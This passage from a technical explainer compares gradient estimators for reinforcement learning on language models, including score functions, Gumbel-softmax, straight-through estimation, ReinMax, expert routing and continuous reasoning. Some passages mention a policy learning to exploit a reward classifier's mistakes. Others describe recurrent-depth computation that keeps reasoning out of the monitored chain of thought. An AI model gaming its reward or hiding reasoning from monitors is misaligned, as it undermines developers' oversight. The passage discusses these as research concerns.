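A small change to the two-token model lets us calculate both. The network now computes a number h at the position that predicts the first token. It adds h to u, and the answer's position reads h through attention and adds it to v_a and v_b. At h = 0 all probabilities are as before, and the gradient for h is 0.15 + 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.31. The first token's score supplies 0.15, and the answer's score supplies the other 0.16 through attention. Blocking attention gradients would therefore leave 0.15, while removing the first token from the loss would leave 0.16.

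### What happens when attention gradients are blocked

Gradients also take the attention route in ordinary next-token training. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) measured how much this route matters there. The paper considers two explanations for other researchers' finding that hidden states at one position help to predict text several tokens later. Under pre-caching, gradients from later tokens train the model to compute things that are useless for the next token but useful further on. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, whatever helps with the next token happens to help with later tokens too.

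To separate these explanations, they trained models with a stop-gradient on the hidden states of earlier positions. Later positions could still attend to those states, and training still updated the weights that compute keys and values from them, but gradients from the loss on later tokens no longer flowed back through the states to change how they were computed.

The first experiment used an artificial task in which computing ahead should help. The target was sometimes a sum of sines of the ten previous inputs, which is much easier to produce if each position has already calculated the sine of its own input. In one version, the error was 0.003 with normal training and 1.03 with blocked gradients, compared with 1.26 for a model that always output zero.

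Blocking the gradients had only a small effect on natural text. A 124-million-parameter model with the GPT-2 design, trained from scratch on sequences of 64 tokens, reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 when gradients were blocked. A version that could not read earlier positions reached 5.33. Blocked training kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier text, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation.

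The gap grew with size among the Pythia models, which ranged from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. These models had already been trained normally, so the comparison partly measures how well they adapt to losing gradients they had relied on. The results are also weak evidence of how large the effect is in reinforcement learning, where a rollout can contain thousands of tokens and early work may matter only at the end. Wu and colleagues also found signs, relevant to long reasoning, that models need these gradients to use filler tokens on a multiplication task. Filler tokens carry no content but give the network extra positions to compute in.

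### How a reward for the answer reaches the reasoning

Developers often grade only the final answer of a response. Split the response into reasoning tokens c and answer tokens a, and let the reward R(a) depend only on the answer. The policy gradient is then

∇J = E [ R(a) · ( Σ_i ∇log π_θ(c_i | x, c_<i) + Σ_j ∇log π_θ(a_j | x, c, a_<j) ) ]

The reward multiplies both sums, whichever tokens the grader reads. This is a special case of the formula in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025), where one reward for the whole response multiplies the score of every token. The estimator may drop rewards that arrive before a given token when weighting that token's score, but the answer's reward arrives after all the reasoning, so it still multiplies the scores of the reasoning tokens.

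In the reasoning terms, averaging over possible answers replaces R(a) with the expected reward after reasoning c, so reasoning that more often leads to a correct answer becomes more likely. The first token of the two-token model gets its credit in the same way.

Training can therefore still affect reasoning that is hidden from the grader. Even if a developer removed the reasoning tokens from the loss, the answer's gradient would reach the computation at their positions through attention, and any change to the shared weights could alter the reasoning in later rollouts.

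Removing tokens from the loss by position gives some evidence of how much their scores matter. In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with only the first or the last 20% of each response in the loss. With the first 20%, responses quickly shrank and accuracy stayed near zero. Training on the last 20% worked better but remained well below training on every token, and it got worse late in the run on harder problems. The tokens near the answer seem to carry the most direct signal, but their scores are not enough without those of earlier tokens.

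### Which tokens carry most of the signal

The logit gradient suggests that a minority of tokens account for most of the signal. Entropy, −Σ_k π_k log π_k, measures how uncertain the model is before it draws a token. It is 0 when one token is certain and 0.85 in the four-token example. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calculated it for over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01, which is the entropy of a choice between two tokens when one has a probability of almost 0.999. Only 20% were above 0.672. On average, entropy was high for words such as "however" and "suppose" and low for word endings and code fragments.

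Wang and colleagues called the high-entropy tokens "forks" and tested whether training on them alone is enough. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and trained on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics tests.

| Base model | All tokens | Top 20% by entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.71% | 54.23% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.40% | 64.39% |
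| Qwen3-32B | 66.59% | 70.69% |

The largest gain was on AIME 2025, where the 32B model improved from 45.63% to 56.67%. Training only on the other 80% of tokens made results much worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that the selected tokens help by keeping the policy exploratory. The models trained on them also wrote longer responses, averaging about 1,400 more tokens for the 32B model, so part of the gain may come from extra reasoning.

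These experiments remove the scores of the other 80% of tokens, but the network still learns at those positions because gradients from high-entropy tokens reach them through attention. The results therefore do not show that the computation there is unimportant.

Later findings support the view that low-entropy tokens carry little signal. According to *ARCA* (2026), the work behind EAPO proves that a token's entropy limits how much credit it can carry. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) found that low-entropy tokens had nearly identical distributions in successful and failed rollouts. Increases and decreases in these tokens' probabilities would then largely cancel. Failed rollouts did, however, have more high-entropy tokens than successful ones.

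It is less clear that the high-entropy tokens are special. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on Qwen3-8B-Base and added a control that trained on a random 20% of tokens. Their averages over four mathematics tests were:

| Tokens in the loss | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 34.39% |
| Random 20% | 33.70% |
| Top 20% by entropy | 34.35% |

The differences are within the variation between runs. Training only on the 20% of tokens with the lowest entropy left accuracy near the floor on most tests and shrank responses to almost nothing. But training on the highest-entropy tokens did no better overall than training on randomly chosen ones, and on AIME it did worse, at 1.84% against 8.12%.

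A random subset works because it estimates the same gradient as the full set, with more noise. *Not All Tokens Are Needed* (2026) makes that estimate unbiased by dividing each selected token's contribution by its chance of selection. With as few as half the tokens, this method matched GRPO using all of them.

The random control does not refute the larger gains that Wang and colleagues found in the 14B and 32B models. At 8B, both groups found almost no difference between training on the selected tokens and training on all tokens. The two groups also scale the loss differently. Wang and colleagues divide it by the total number of tokens, while Li and colleagues' main objective divides it by the number of selected tokens, which gives each selected token about five times the weight.

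Entropy is at best a rough guide to which choices matter. The average gradient, π_k(Q_k − V), is nonzero only when the choice is uncertain and the options differ in later reward, and entropy measures only the uncertainty. The 100 irrelevant coin flips added to the two-token model earlier each have an entropy of 0.69, above the threshold of 0.672, although their true gradient is zero. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) found that entropy can be high where the model is choosing between near-equivalents such as "company" and "company's", so it instead identifies forks by substituting tokens and sampling continuations. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found that the 1% of tokens with the highest entropy were mostly formatting symbols and terms such as "sqrt", while words that signal a change of course, such as "Wait" and "Perhaps",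 were common among the tokens with the lowest probability.

*Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) warns that giving extra weight to improbable tokens can destabilise training and add variance. This happens because a sampled token with a probability close to zero gets almost the full advantage in the gradient on its logit.

### The choice of experts

Many large models contain a second discrete choice. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers hold many small networks, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 such layers and uses 8 of 128 experts in each. A router scores the experts, keeps the highest-scoring ones, and turns their scores into weights with a softmax. The layer's output is the weighted sum of the selected experts' outputs.

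*Router Drift Control* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the gradients for one token in such a layer. Each selected expert gets a gradient in proportion to its weight. The router's score for a selected expert rises if that expert's output would reduce the loss more than the weighted average of the selected experts' outputs, and falls if it would reduce the loss less. Unselected experts and their router scores get zero gradient from that token, though they may get gradients from other tokens.

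The score function does not fill this gap, because standard routing is deterministic. *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same text always activates the same experts. The selection therefore has no probability of its own to differentiate. If a small change in the weights makes one expert overtake another, the token probabilities jump, and the expected reward can jump with them. Both backpropagation and the score-function estimator miss this, so the discrete choice of experts, unlike the choice of tokens, does cause a gap in the gradient.

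He et al. add noise to part of the expert selection during sampling, so the model tries experts it would otherwise leave out. The most confident choices stay fixed, and the remaining experts come from a pool of plausible candidates. The trainer then reuses the experts recorded during sampling when it updates the model. On Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, this raised average accuracy on mathematics by 3.2 percentage points over GRPO.

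Routing also amplifies the small numerical differences between the sampling engine and the training engine. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems, then ran the answers through the training engine. About 10% of router decisions differed between the two engines, and 94% of tokens used a different expert in at least one layer. The training engine can therefore compute gradients for experts that did not help generate the token.

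Their remedy is rollout routing replay, in which the sampling engine records which experts it used and the trainer uses the same ones. The trainer still calculates how much weight to give each expert from its own router scores, so the router continues to learn. Replay halved the divergence between the two engines' token probabilities, to nearly the level of a model without experts. In one set-up, GRPO reached a best average of 62.23% on mathematics tests and collapsed at step 60. With replay, it reached 71.83% and remained stable for all 180 steps. Recording and replaying the choices of experts slowed training by 3.45%.

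Developers have adopted replay. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that uses only one expert per layer, so a single flip changes the layer's whole computation. Replay stabilized training at learning rates that had previously been unstable. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a training framework with built-in replay, but cautions that the benefit may be limited when sampling and training run at the same time, because other sources of mismatch remain.

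One drawback of replay, as Zheng and colleagues explain, is that the trainer optimises a policy that uses the recorded experts instead of the ones its own router would choose. They also describe a milder version, which replays the experts that the training engine chose before the batch's first update. This leaves the policy unaltered for that update but not for later ones, and it does not remove the mismatch between engines. *PR2* (2026) adds that replay can prevent gradients from reaching experts that the router would select after further updates.

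Jin and colleagues keep the trainer's own routing and discard the responses whose use of experts has shifted most, usually 8% of them. When sampling and training ran at the same time, their method averaged 4.5 points more than replay on AIME 2024 and 2025. It was slightly worse on a set of logic puzzles. The comparison somewhat favours their method because they combined it with importance-ratio corrections but ran replay without them. Those corrections alone averaged 5.5 points less on AIME than the full method, so the filtering does seem to help.

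### The shape of the accumulated weight change

The gradient reaches nearly every weight in a model without experts, but the useful part of the resulting change may be simple. When a matrix W multiplies an input vector x, one token's contribution to the gradient of W is the outer product of the gradient on the output and x. This product is a matrix of rank 1, meaning that all its columns are multiples of a single vector. The sum over thousands of tokens with different inputs can have a much higher rank.

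Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, examined that sum. They subtracted the original weights from the trained weights and split the change in each matrix into rank-1 parts, ordered by size. They then scaled the largest part up to the size of the full change and added only that part to the original model. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, describing this part takes about 8,200 numbers, while the full change takes 16.8 million.

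Across models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, the rebuilt models averaged 99.17% of the trained models' reasoning performance. Cai and colleagues describe this as recovering over 99% of the gains, but 99.17% is the ratio of the rebuilt model's accuracy to the trained model's. If training raised a model's accuracy from 40% to 50%, a rebuilt model with that ratio would score 49.6%, recovering about 96% of the gain.

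Fine-tuning on fixed texts and distillation, which trains a model on another model's outputs, did not show this pattern, and their weight changes were ten to a hundred times larger. In reinforcement learning, the dominant part changed almost linearly over training, closely enough to extrapolate. For one run with DAPO, Cai and colleagues predicted the final weights from the first 40% of training. The predicted weights reached an average accuracy of 53.31%, compared with 53.38% for the full run. The same method lost about two points with GRPO and with RLOO.

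A rank-1 change can still reach the whole model, because each matrix in every layer has its own rank-1 part, which can alter every entry of the matrix. The evidence comes mostly from mathematics tasks, and training on a wider range of tasks might need more directions. *Some Interesting Papers on RLVR*, an informal forum post, describes another study that found reinforcement learning leaves about 80% of weights unchanged, compared with about 20% for fine-tuning. That study also reported that the changes have full rank, though the post's author doubts how it calculated rank. The two results are compatible, because a change can have full rank while its rank-1 part produces nearly all of its effect.

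## Choosing an estimator for the sampled step

The score-function estimator needs only the value of the reward, which is all that a unit test provides. A reward model is a neural network, so it also provides a derivative, which shows how the grade would change if the text changed slightly. Several estimators use that derivative to find the direction in which to move each token choice, whereas the score-function estimator must estimate the direction from many graded rollouts. The derivative-based estimators usually add bias, need more memory, or both.

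### Replacing a token with a weighted mixture

The standard relaxation is Gumbel-softmax, published in 2017 by Jang and colleagues and by Maddison and colleagues. It starts from an exact way to sample a token.

1. For every token in the vocabulary, the software draws a noise value g = −log(−log u), where u is uniform between 0 and 1. This is called Gumbel noise.
2. It adds each noise value to that token's log-probability.
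3. It picks the token with the largest total.

Each token wins with exactly the probability that the policy gives it. All the randomness is now in the noise, which no parameter affects, but picking the largest total is still a jump. The relaxation replaces the third step with a softmax:

y_k = exp((log π_k + g_k)/τ) / Σ_j exp((log π_j + g_j)/τ)

The temperature τ sets how close the weights y come to a single choice. If the four tokens with probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02 get noise values of 0.1, 1.8, −0.5 and 0.4, token 2 has the largest sum of log-probability and noise. At τ = 1 the weights are 0.38, 0.59, 0.02 and 0.01, and at τ = 0.1 token 2 has a weight of 0.99.

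A language model converts each input token into a vector called an embedding. With Gumbel-softmax, the model receives a weighted average of the embeddings instead. This average changes smoothly with the logits, so backpropagation can pass through it.

The drawback is that training now uses inputs that never occur when the model writes text. For example, suppose d is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and training minimises the loss f(d) = (d − 0.45)². The loss is 0.3025 when d = 1 and 0.2025 when d = 0, so its average is 0.2025 + 0.1p. The true derivative with respect to p is 0.1 everywhere, so the best policy always draws 0.

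The relaxation lets d take values between 0 and 1, and the loss falls to zero at d = 0.45, a value no real draw can take. At p = 0.2 and τ = 1, the average relaxed loss is about 0.09, less than half the lowest loss any real policy can achieve. The average derivative is −0.14, which has the wrong sign. Lowering the temperature reduces this bias but adds noise. At τ = 0.1, the average derivative is 0.04, and its standard deviation rises from 0.36 to about 1.5. At τ = 0.01, the average is 0.094 and the standard deviation is about 4.7.

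### Straight-through estimation

The straight-through estimator keeps the real token in the forward pass and uses a smooth substitute only for the derivative. In code, the network reads

y = hard − stop(soft) + soft

Here "hard" is a vector with a 1 for the sampled token and 0 elsewhere, and "soft" is a vector of smooth weights. In the forward pass, the two soft terms cancel, so the network receives an ordinary token. In the backward pass, only the last term has a derivative, so the gradient passes through the soft weights to the logits. The original version by Bengio and colleagues uses the policy's probabilities as the soft weights, and a later version uses the Gumbel-softmax weights.

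For the example above, the original version multiplies the slope of the loss at the sampled value, 2(d − 0.45), by 1, the derivative of p with respect to itself. The slope is 1.1 when d = 1 and −0.9 when d = 0. The average is

1.1p − 0.9(1 − p) = 2(p − 0.45)

At p = 0.2 this is −0.5, although the true derivative is 0.1. Gradient descent would raise p to 0.45 and stop there, with an average loss of 0.2475 instead of 0.2025.

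The error arises because straight-through estimation uses the slope of the loss at the sampled value of d instead of the difference in loss between d = 0 and d = 1, which is 0.1. The estimate is exact only when the loss is a straight line. The same problem affects a reward model. It was trained on the embeddings of real tokens and not the space between them, so its slope at one token may be a poor guide to its grade for another.

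In this example, straight-through estimation is also noisier than the score-function estimator without a baseline. At p = 0.2, their standard deviations are 0.80 and 0.71. Straight-through estimation becomes less noisy than the score-function estimator when there are many choices. Suppose the loss is the sum of 10,000 such terms, each with its own independent draw and its own p. Straight-through estimation gives each draw the slope of its own term, so the standard deviation stays at 0.80. The score-function estimator multiplies each score by the total loss, so its standard deviation rises to about 10, even with the average loss as a baseline.

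### Control variates

A control variate reduces noise without adding bias. It is a random quantity g that tends to rise and fall with the estimate h. The trainer subtracts it and adds back its average:

h − η·g + η·E[g]

The mean stays the same for any constant η. With the best η, the variance falls to 1 − ρ² of its original value, where ρ is the correlation between h and g, so a correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the variance. A baseline is the simplest case, in which g is the score. The score averages to zero, so no mean needs to be added back.

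REBAR combines the score function with a relaxation, as Wang and Bui (2026) explain in *Beyond ReinMax*. Here h is the loss times the score, and g is the same product with the relaxed loss in place of the real one. The two losses are close because they use the same noise, so much of the variation cancels. The average of g has no formula, but backpropagation through the relaxed loss gives an unbiased estimate of it with little noise. The relaxation's bias is subtracted once and added once, so it cancels. Each estimate requires the loss at the real choice and at two relaxed ones, and the loss must be differentiable.

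RELAX, which Grathwohl and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces the relaxed loss with the output of a small neural network trained to minimize the variance of the gradient estimate. The estimate is unbiased whatever the network outputs. Because backpropagation passes through this network instead of the loss, RELAX also works with a reward that has no derivative.

DisARM (Dong, Mnih and Tucker, 2020) applies to binary choices and does not need a derivative either. It makes two draws from one random number u, using u for the first and 1 − u for the second, so that they differ as often as possible. The estimate is zero if the draws agree; otherwise it is the difference in loss, multiplied by a factor that makes the average correct. At p = 0.2 the two draws differ 40% of the time, compared with 32% for independent draws, which lowers the standard deviation from 0.15 to 0.12.

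Researchers developed these methods mainly for models with small discrete variables. A response is harder to handle because each relaxed token changes the distribution of the next one. The relaxed text would probably drift from the sampled text, which would weaken the correlation REBAR depends on. A group baseline needs only more rollouts, which a trainer can generate in parallel.

### ReinMax and its successors

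ReinMax, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, reduces the bias of straight-through estimation. It approximates the difference in loss between two choices by averaging the slopes at both ends instead of using one. In the example, the average of −0.9 and 1.1 is 0.1, which equals the true difference. The method is exact for any quadratic loss but not in general. For a loss of d³, the averaged slope is 1.5, but the true difference is 1. He and Wu's proof implies that some failure of this kind is unavoidable.

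ReinMax needs only one draw and one derivative of the loss. It moves the policy's probabilities halfway towards the sampled choice, calculates the straight-through estimate there, doubles it, and subtracts half of the ordinary straight-through estimate. The halfway point depends on the draw, which adds noise and raises the standard deviation in the example from 0.80 to 1.3.

Wang and Bui measured the same effect in a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and then reconstruct it. Theirs compressed the data into a few discrete choices. The standard deviation was 7.40 for ReinMax and 2.73 for straight-through estimation. ReinMax's fell to 2.87 when they calculated the halfway point from the most likely choice instead of the sampled one. This confirmed the source of the noise, but the change added too much bias to be useful.

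They then proposed two practical remedies. ReinMax-Rao replaces the noisy term with an average over many Gumbel noise values that would have led to the same choice. ReinMax-CV keeps the noisy term and uses a similar average in a control variate. Both trained autoencoders better than ReinMax, but they have more bias in practice, and averaging over the noise makes them about three times slower than the simpler estimators.

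The table compares the estimators on the example at p = 0.2, where the true derivative is 0.1.

| Estimator | Draws | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score function, no baseline | 1 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| Score function, leave-one-out baseline | 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| DisARM | 2 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Gumbel-softmax, τ = 1 | 1 | −0.14 | 0.36 |
| Straight-through | 1 | −0.50 | 0.80 |
| ReinMax | 1 | 0.10 | 1.3 |

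### Backpropagating a reward through text

*GRADE* (Nel, 2026) tested relaxation on a language model. The policy, Qwen3-4B, had to continue a film review so that it sounded positive. The reward model was a sentiment classifier that Nel trained on 5,000 IMDB film reviews. The better of the two versions of GRADE works as follows.

1. At each position, the software calculates Gumbel-softmax weights for the next token and applies the straight-through formula, so the model reads a real token.
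2. The reward model reads the same tokens through its own embeddings and outputs a score.
3. Backpropagation carries the derivative of the score through the reward model to each token's weights, and from there into the policy.

The gradient can therefore reach a token choice directly, not through its score. It also passes through the token's embedding to everything the policy wrote afterwards. This requires a differentiable reward model that shares the policy's vocabulary, which rules out unit tests, human ratings and most existing reward models from other developers.

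Nel compared GRADE with PPO and with REINFORCE, which used a running average of past rewards as its baseline. Each method ran for 250 steps of 16 samples, with up to 64 new tokens per sample.

| Method | Reward on test prompts | Standard deviation of gradient |
|---|---|---|
| GRADE, straight-through | 0.763 | 0.003 |
| REINFORCE | 0.617 | 0.050 |
| GRADE, relaxed tokens only | 0.590 | 68.44 |
| PPO | 0.510 | not reported |

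The straight-through version got the highest reward, and its gradient had a standard deviation more than 14 times lower than that of REINFORCE. The gradient sometimes exploded with relaxed tokens alone.

This is evidence that backpropagation through sampled text can work, but only weak evidence that it works better. Nel reports no repeated runs, and the significance tests compare rewards from different steps of the same run, so they do not measure how much results vary between runs. All methods used the same learning rate, and REINFORCE hardly changed the original model, so it may have needed larger steps or a group baseline. The figures for gradient noise are also hard to interpret without the size of the average gradient, because a gradient with a small standard deviation is still mostly noise if its average is much smaller.

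The straight-through version moved much further from the original model than REINFORCE did, and its updates followed the derivative of the same classifier that graded the result. A policy trained this way could learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes, and the experiment did not independently check the quality of the text.

*GRADE* also sketches a proof that, under mild conditions, the relaxed gradient always has lower variance than the score-function estimator. The example with f(d) = (d − 0.45)² contradicts this at a temperature of 0.1, where the relaxed estimate has about twice the standard deviation of the score-function estimate. Nel's run stopped after 250 steps of a schedule designed for 2,000, when the temperature was still about 1.8, so it did not reach temperatures that low.

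Memory would be the main obstacle with longer responses. The score-function estimator lets the trainer process every position of the finished text at once. With relaxation, each position's input depends on the previous position's logits, so backpropagation must go through the generation steps one by one. Nel kept only the 256 most likely tokens at each step and recalculated intermediate results to save memory, but a run still took two hours, compared with one hour for REINFORCE. A 10,000-token reasoning response would require a chain of 10,000 steps, and with a vocabulary of 50,000, the token weights alone would amount to 500 million numbers.

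### Differentiating one part exactly

A trainer can use different estimators for different parts of a computation. In the two-token model, it could sample the first token and then use the exact probability of a correct answer instead of sampling an answer. This probability is 0.8 after *a* and 0.2 after *b*. With a baseline of 0.5, every rollout gives 0.15 for u, as with an exact critic at λ = 0. The estimate for v_a is 0.16 if the first token is *a* and 0 otherwise. Its average is still 0.08, and its variance falls from 0.0096, for the score function without a baseline, to 0.0064.

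Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, prove that this substitution never increases the variance when only one exact answer earns the reward. Their method, JEPO, extends the idea to tasks where checking an answer is difficult, such as writing proofs. It needs a reference answer a\* for each problem. The aim is to make a\* more likely after the model's own reasoning c. The natural objective is the log of the average probability, log E_c[π_θ(a\* | x, c)], but samples do not give an unbiased gradient for the log of an average. JEPO therefore uses the average of the log, which by Jensen's inequality is never larger:

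E_c [ log π_θ(a\* | x, c) ] ≤ log E_c [ π_θ(a\* | x, c) ]

For one sample of reasoning, the gradient estimate is

log π_θ(a\* | x, c) · ∇log π_θ(c | x) + ∇log π_θ(a\* | x, c)

The first term is a score-function estimate for the reasoning, with the log-probability of the reference answer as the reward. The second is the ordinary gradient for fine-tuning on a fixed text. The reference answer already exists, so the trainer does not sample one.

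Using a bound changes the objective. In the two-token model, with the correct answer as the reference, the log of the average probability is log 0.5 = −0.69, while the bound, which is the average of the log probabilities, is −0.92. JEPO can narrow this gap by averaging the probabilities over several samples of reasoning before taking the log. With two samples, the bound rises to −0.80.

Tang and colleagues tested JEPO on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. On MATH, a set of problems with short answers, the version with several samples was about as accurate on test problems as reinforcement learning with an automatic checker. On a harder set, the checker could not handle at least 40% of the answers. There, JEPO improved faster than reinforcement learning when another language model helped grade the results, but more slowly when only the checker graded them. JEPO also gave reference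 proofs a higher likelihood than fine-tuning did, but Tang and colleagues did not assess any proofs the model wrote.

The best weight on the fine-tuning term was 0.01 or less on MATH and about 1 on proofs, where removing the term led to worse results. Tang and colleagues suggest that a larger weight on MATH teaches the model to memorise the answer whatever the reasoning. When the two terms have unequal weights, the update no longer follows the gradient of the original bound. JEPO also rewards only the exact reference answer, while a good checker accepts every equivalent form.

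*You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning* (Dauncey and Wattenhofer, 2026) uses a mixed estimator to learn how to split text into tokens. Its model reads bytes and samples whether to end a token after each one. Following Schulman and colleagues' rule for mixed graphs, the paper uses backpropagation for the predicted next-byte probabilities and the score function for the sampled boundaries. The reward for the boundaries is the log-probability of the bytes that follow.

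The score-function part was too noisy to learn from on its own, because the model makes thousands of boundary decisions per sequence and the trainer can afford only one sample of them. Dauncey and Wattenhofer made three changes:

- They subtracted a prediction from an early layer, which estimates how hard each byte is to predict regardless of the boundaries.
- They subtracted the average over the batch at each position.
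- They gave less weight to bytes further from the boundary, which adds a small bias.

They compared the result with two straight-through methods in models of 147 million parameters. They measured how many bits each model needs to encode each byte of unseen web text, so lower is better.

| Token boundaries | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Score function | 1.297 |
| Copied from a standard tokeniser | 1.299 |
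| Straight-through (Nawrot and colleagues) | 1.372 |
| Evenly spaced | 1.376 |
| Straight-through (Hwang and colleagues) | 1.386 |

This comparison should favour straight-through methods because the loss is differentiable. However, one of the two straight-through methods was barely better than evenly spaced boundaries, and the other was slightly worse. The model trained with the score-function estimator matched the standard tokeniser and mostly learned to place boundaries at spaces. The models were small, though, and other work found the benefits of this kind of architecture only with several hundred times as much computing power. Dauncey and Wattenhofer also note that straight-through methods work well for routing in mixture-of-experts models, where each token involves too many decisions for a score-function estimate.

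### Reasoning in continuous vectors

A model can also reason without sampling tokens. In soft thinking, the model's input at each reasoning step is the average of all token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities, and the model returns to ordinary tokens for the answer. The reasoning is then a deterministic, differentiable function of the prompt, so backpropagation could pass through all of it, but memory is again the obstacle. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that memory limited Coconut, a related method that feeds the model's last hidden state back in as the next input, to six such steps.

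Butt and colleagues instead put randomness back. They add Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, to each averaged embedding h and treat the noisy vector h̃ as the action that the policy sampled. Its log-probability density is

log π_θ(h̃) = −‖h̃ − h‖² / (2σ²) + constant

Here σ is the size of the noise. The score is (h̃ − h)/σ² multiplied by the derivative of h with respect to the parameters. If a noisy vector leads to a correct answer, the update moves h towards it. The rest of the algorithm, including the leave-one-out baseline, is the same as for tokens. This let Butt and colleagues train with up to 512 reasoning vectors with little extra computation.

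They also tested a version they call fuzzy tokens, where h is almost exactly the embedding of the most likely token. The table gives results for Llama 3.2 3B, trained on MATH and tested on 500 held-out problems with ordinary tokens.

| Training | Correct in one attempt | Correct in at least one of 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary tokens | 49.1% | 78.7% |
| Fuzzy tokens | 48.5% | 81.5% |
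| Soft tokens | 44.5% | 82.2% |

Across all the models and datasets tested, the three kinds of training performed similarly on single attempts, and training with noise did better over 32 attempts. In this table, that advantage comes from preserving the original model's variety, not from solving more problems than the original model could. Fuzzy tokens kept most of the advantage although they barely mix tokens, which suggests that the noise matters more than the mixture. All three kinds of training generally gave the best results when the model used ordinary tokens at test time. *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (2025) describes a related method that mixes a chosen number of tokens instead of the whole vocabulary.

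Zheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *SofT-GRPO*, argue that noise on the embedding assigns credit poorly. There are many more tokens than dimensions in an embedding, so a helpful change in the vector does not identify which token's probability should rise. They add Gumbel noise to the log-probabilities instead, convert the totals into a mixture with a temperature of 0.1, and treat the noisy totals as the action. The gradient on the log-probability of token i is then the advantage multiplied by

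1 − exp(−g_i)

where g_i is the noise that token i received. If the rollout does well, tokens that the noise favoured become more likely, and tokens it held back become less likely. Several tokens therefore get credit at each step.

The extra actions also add noise to the gradient. In the two-token model, the score for u has a variance of 0.25 when the action is the sampled token, but 0.5 when the action is the pair of noisy totals. If the reward depends only on which token has the larger total, the added variance carries no information. At a temperature of 0.1, the mixture is often close to a single token.

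SofT-GRPO was only 0.13 percentage points better than ordinary GRPO on single attempts, averaged over three models and five mathematics tests. Over 32 attempts, it was 2.19 points better. Training collapsed when Zheng and colleagues raised the temperature to 0.25, and also when they stopped excluding the least likely tokens. They attribute the collapses to mixtures unlike any input the model had seen.

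Both methods use the score function even though the reasoning is continuous. Backpropagating through long chains still takes a lot of computation, and a pass/fail checker still has no derivative. Continuous reasoning also doesn't settle whether a model's outputs can influence its later updates.

### Looping layers before each token

With recurrent depth, the network runs some of its layers several times before it produces each token, which adds computation without adding a random step. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that a model can do only a limited amount of work in one step, so it writes down intermediate results and reads them back. Looping the layers increases how much work the model does in each step.

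A looped model samples nothing between loops, so the loops need no score terms and no relaxation. The gradient on a sampled token's logits passes back through every loop by the ordinary chain rule, and more loops require more memory or recomputation. The token sampled after the last loop is still a random draw, so it gets credit through its score term. In *LoopCD* (2026), for example, the looped model Huginn-0125 runs up to 32 loops per token. Researchers can read off a set of logits after each loop, but the model produces only one token from them.

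OpenAI appears to use this technique in its Astra models. The Information first reported this on 1 September 2026 in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*. Kahn (2026) wrote in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that the technique applies to only part of the network. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited its use so that people could still read the model's reasoning, and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said that OpenAI would share more about the architecture later. Raschka (2026) still referred to "architecture rumors" in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* on 9 September, after GPT-6 Astra's release. These accounts do not establish how many loops Astra runs or how OpenAI trains them.

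The safety concern is that work done inside the loops does not appear in the written reasoning, which developers monitor for unwanted behaviour. Several experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further.

### Which estimator fits which reward

The choice of estimator usually depends on the reward. If the reward comes from a checker or a person, the options are the score function and the control variates that do not need the reward's derivative. If the reward is differentiable and responses are short, relaxation is also possible, but its bias can lead to updates in the wrong direction. Where part of the objective depends directly on the parameters, differentiating that part exactly takes little computation and often reduces noise.

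| Estimator | What it needs | Bias | Variance | Memory and computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score function with a group baseline | Reward values, several rollouts per prompt | None, if the trainer does not rescale by the group's spread | High, and grows with length | Low: one backward pass over finished text |
| Gumbel-softmax | Differentiable reward that accepts mixtures | High at high temperature | High at low temperature | High: backpropagation through every generation step |
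| Straight-through | Differentiable reward that shares the vocabulary | Yes, unless the reward is linear | Often low with many choices | High for text, for the same reason |
| ReinMax | Same as straight-through | Lower; none for quadratic rewards | Higher than straight-through | Similar to straight-through |
| ReinMax-Rao and ReinMax-CV | Same as straight-through | Higher than ReinMax | Lower than ReinMax | About three times slower |
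| REBAR | Differentiable reward | None | Low if the relaxed reward tracks the real one | High: three reward evaluations per estimate |
| RELAX | Reward values and a small extra network | None | Depends on how well the network fits | Moderate: the network needs training too |
| DisARM | Reward values, binary choices | None | Lower than two independent draws | Two reward evaluations per estimate |
| Mixed, as in JEPO | A part of the objective that is differentiable | None for the objective it uses, which may be a bound | Often lower than the score function alone | Close to the score function |
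| Noise as the action | Continuous reasoning vectors, reward values | None for the noisy policy | High, like the score function | Slightly above the score function |
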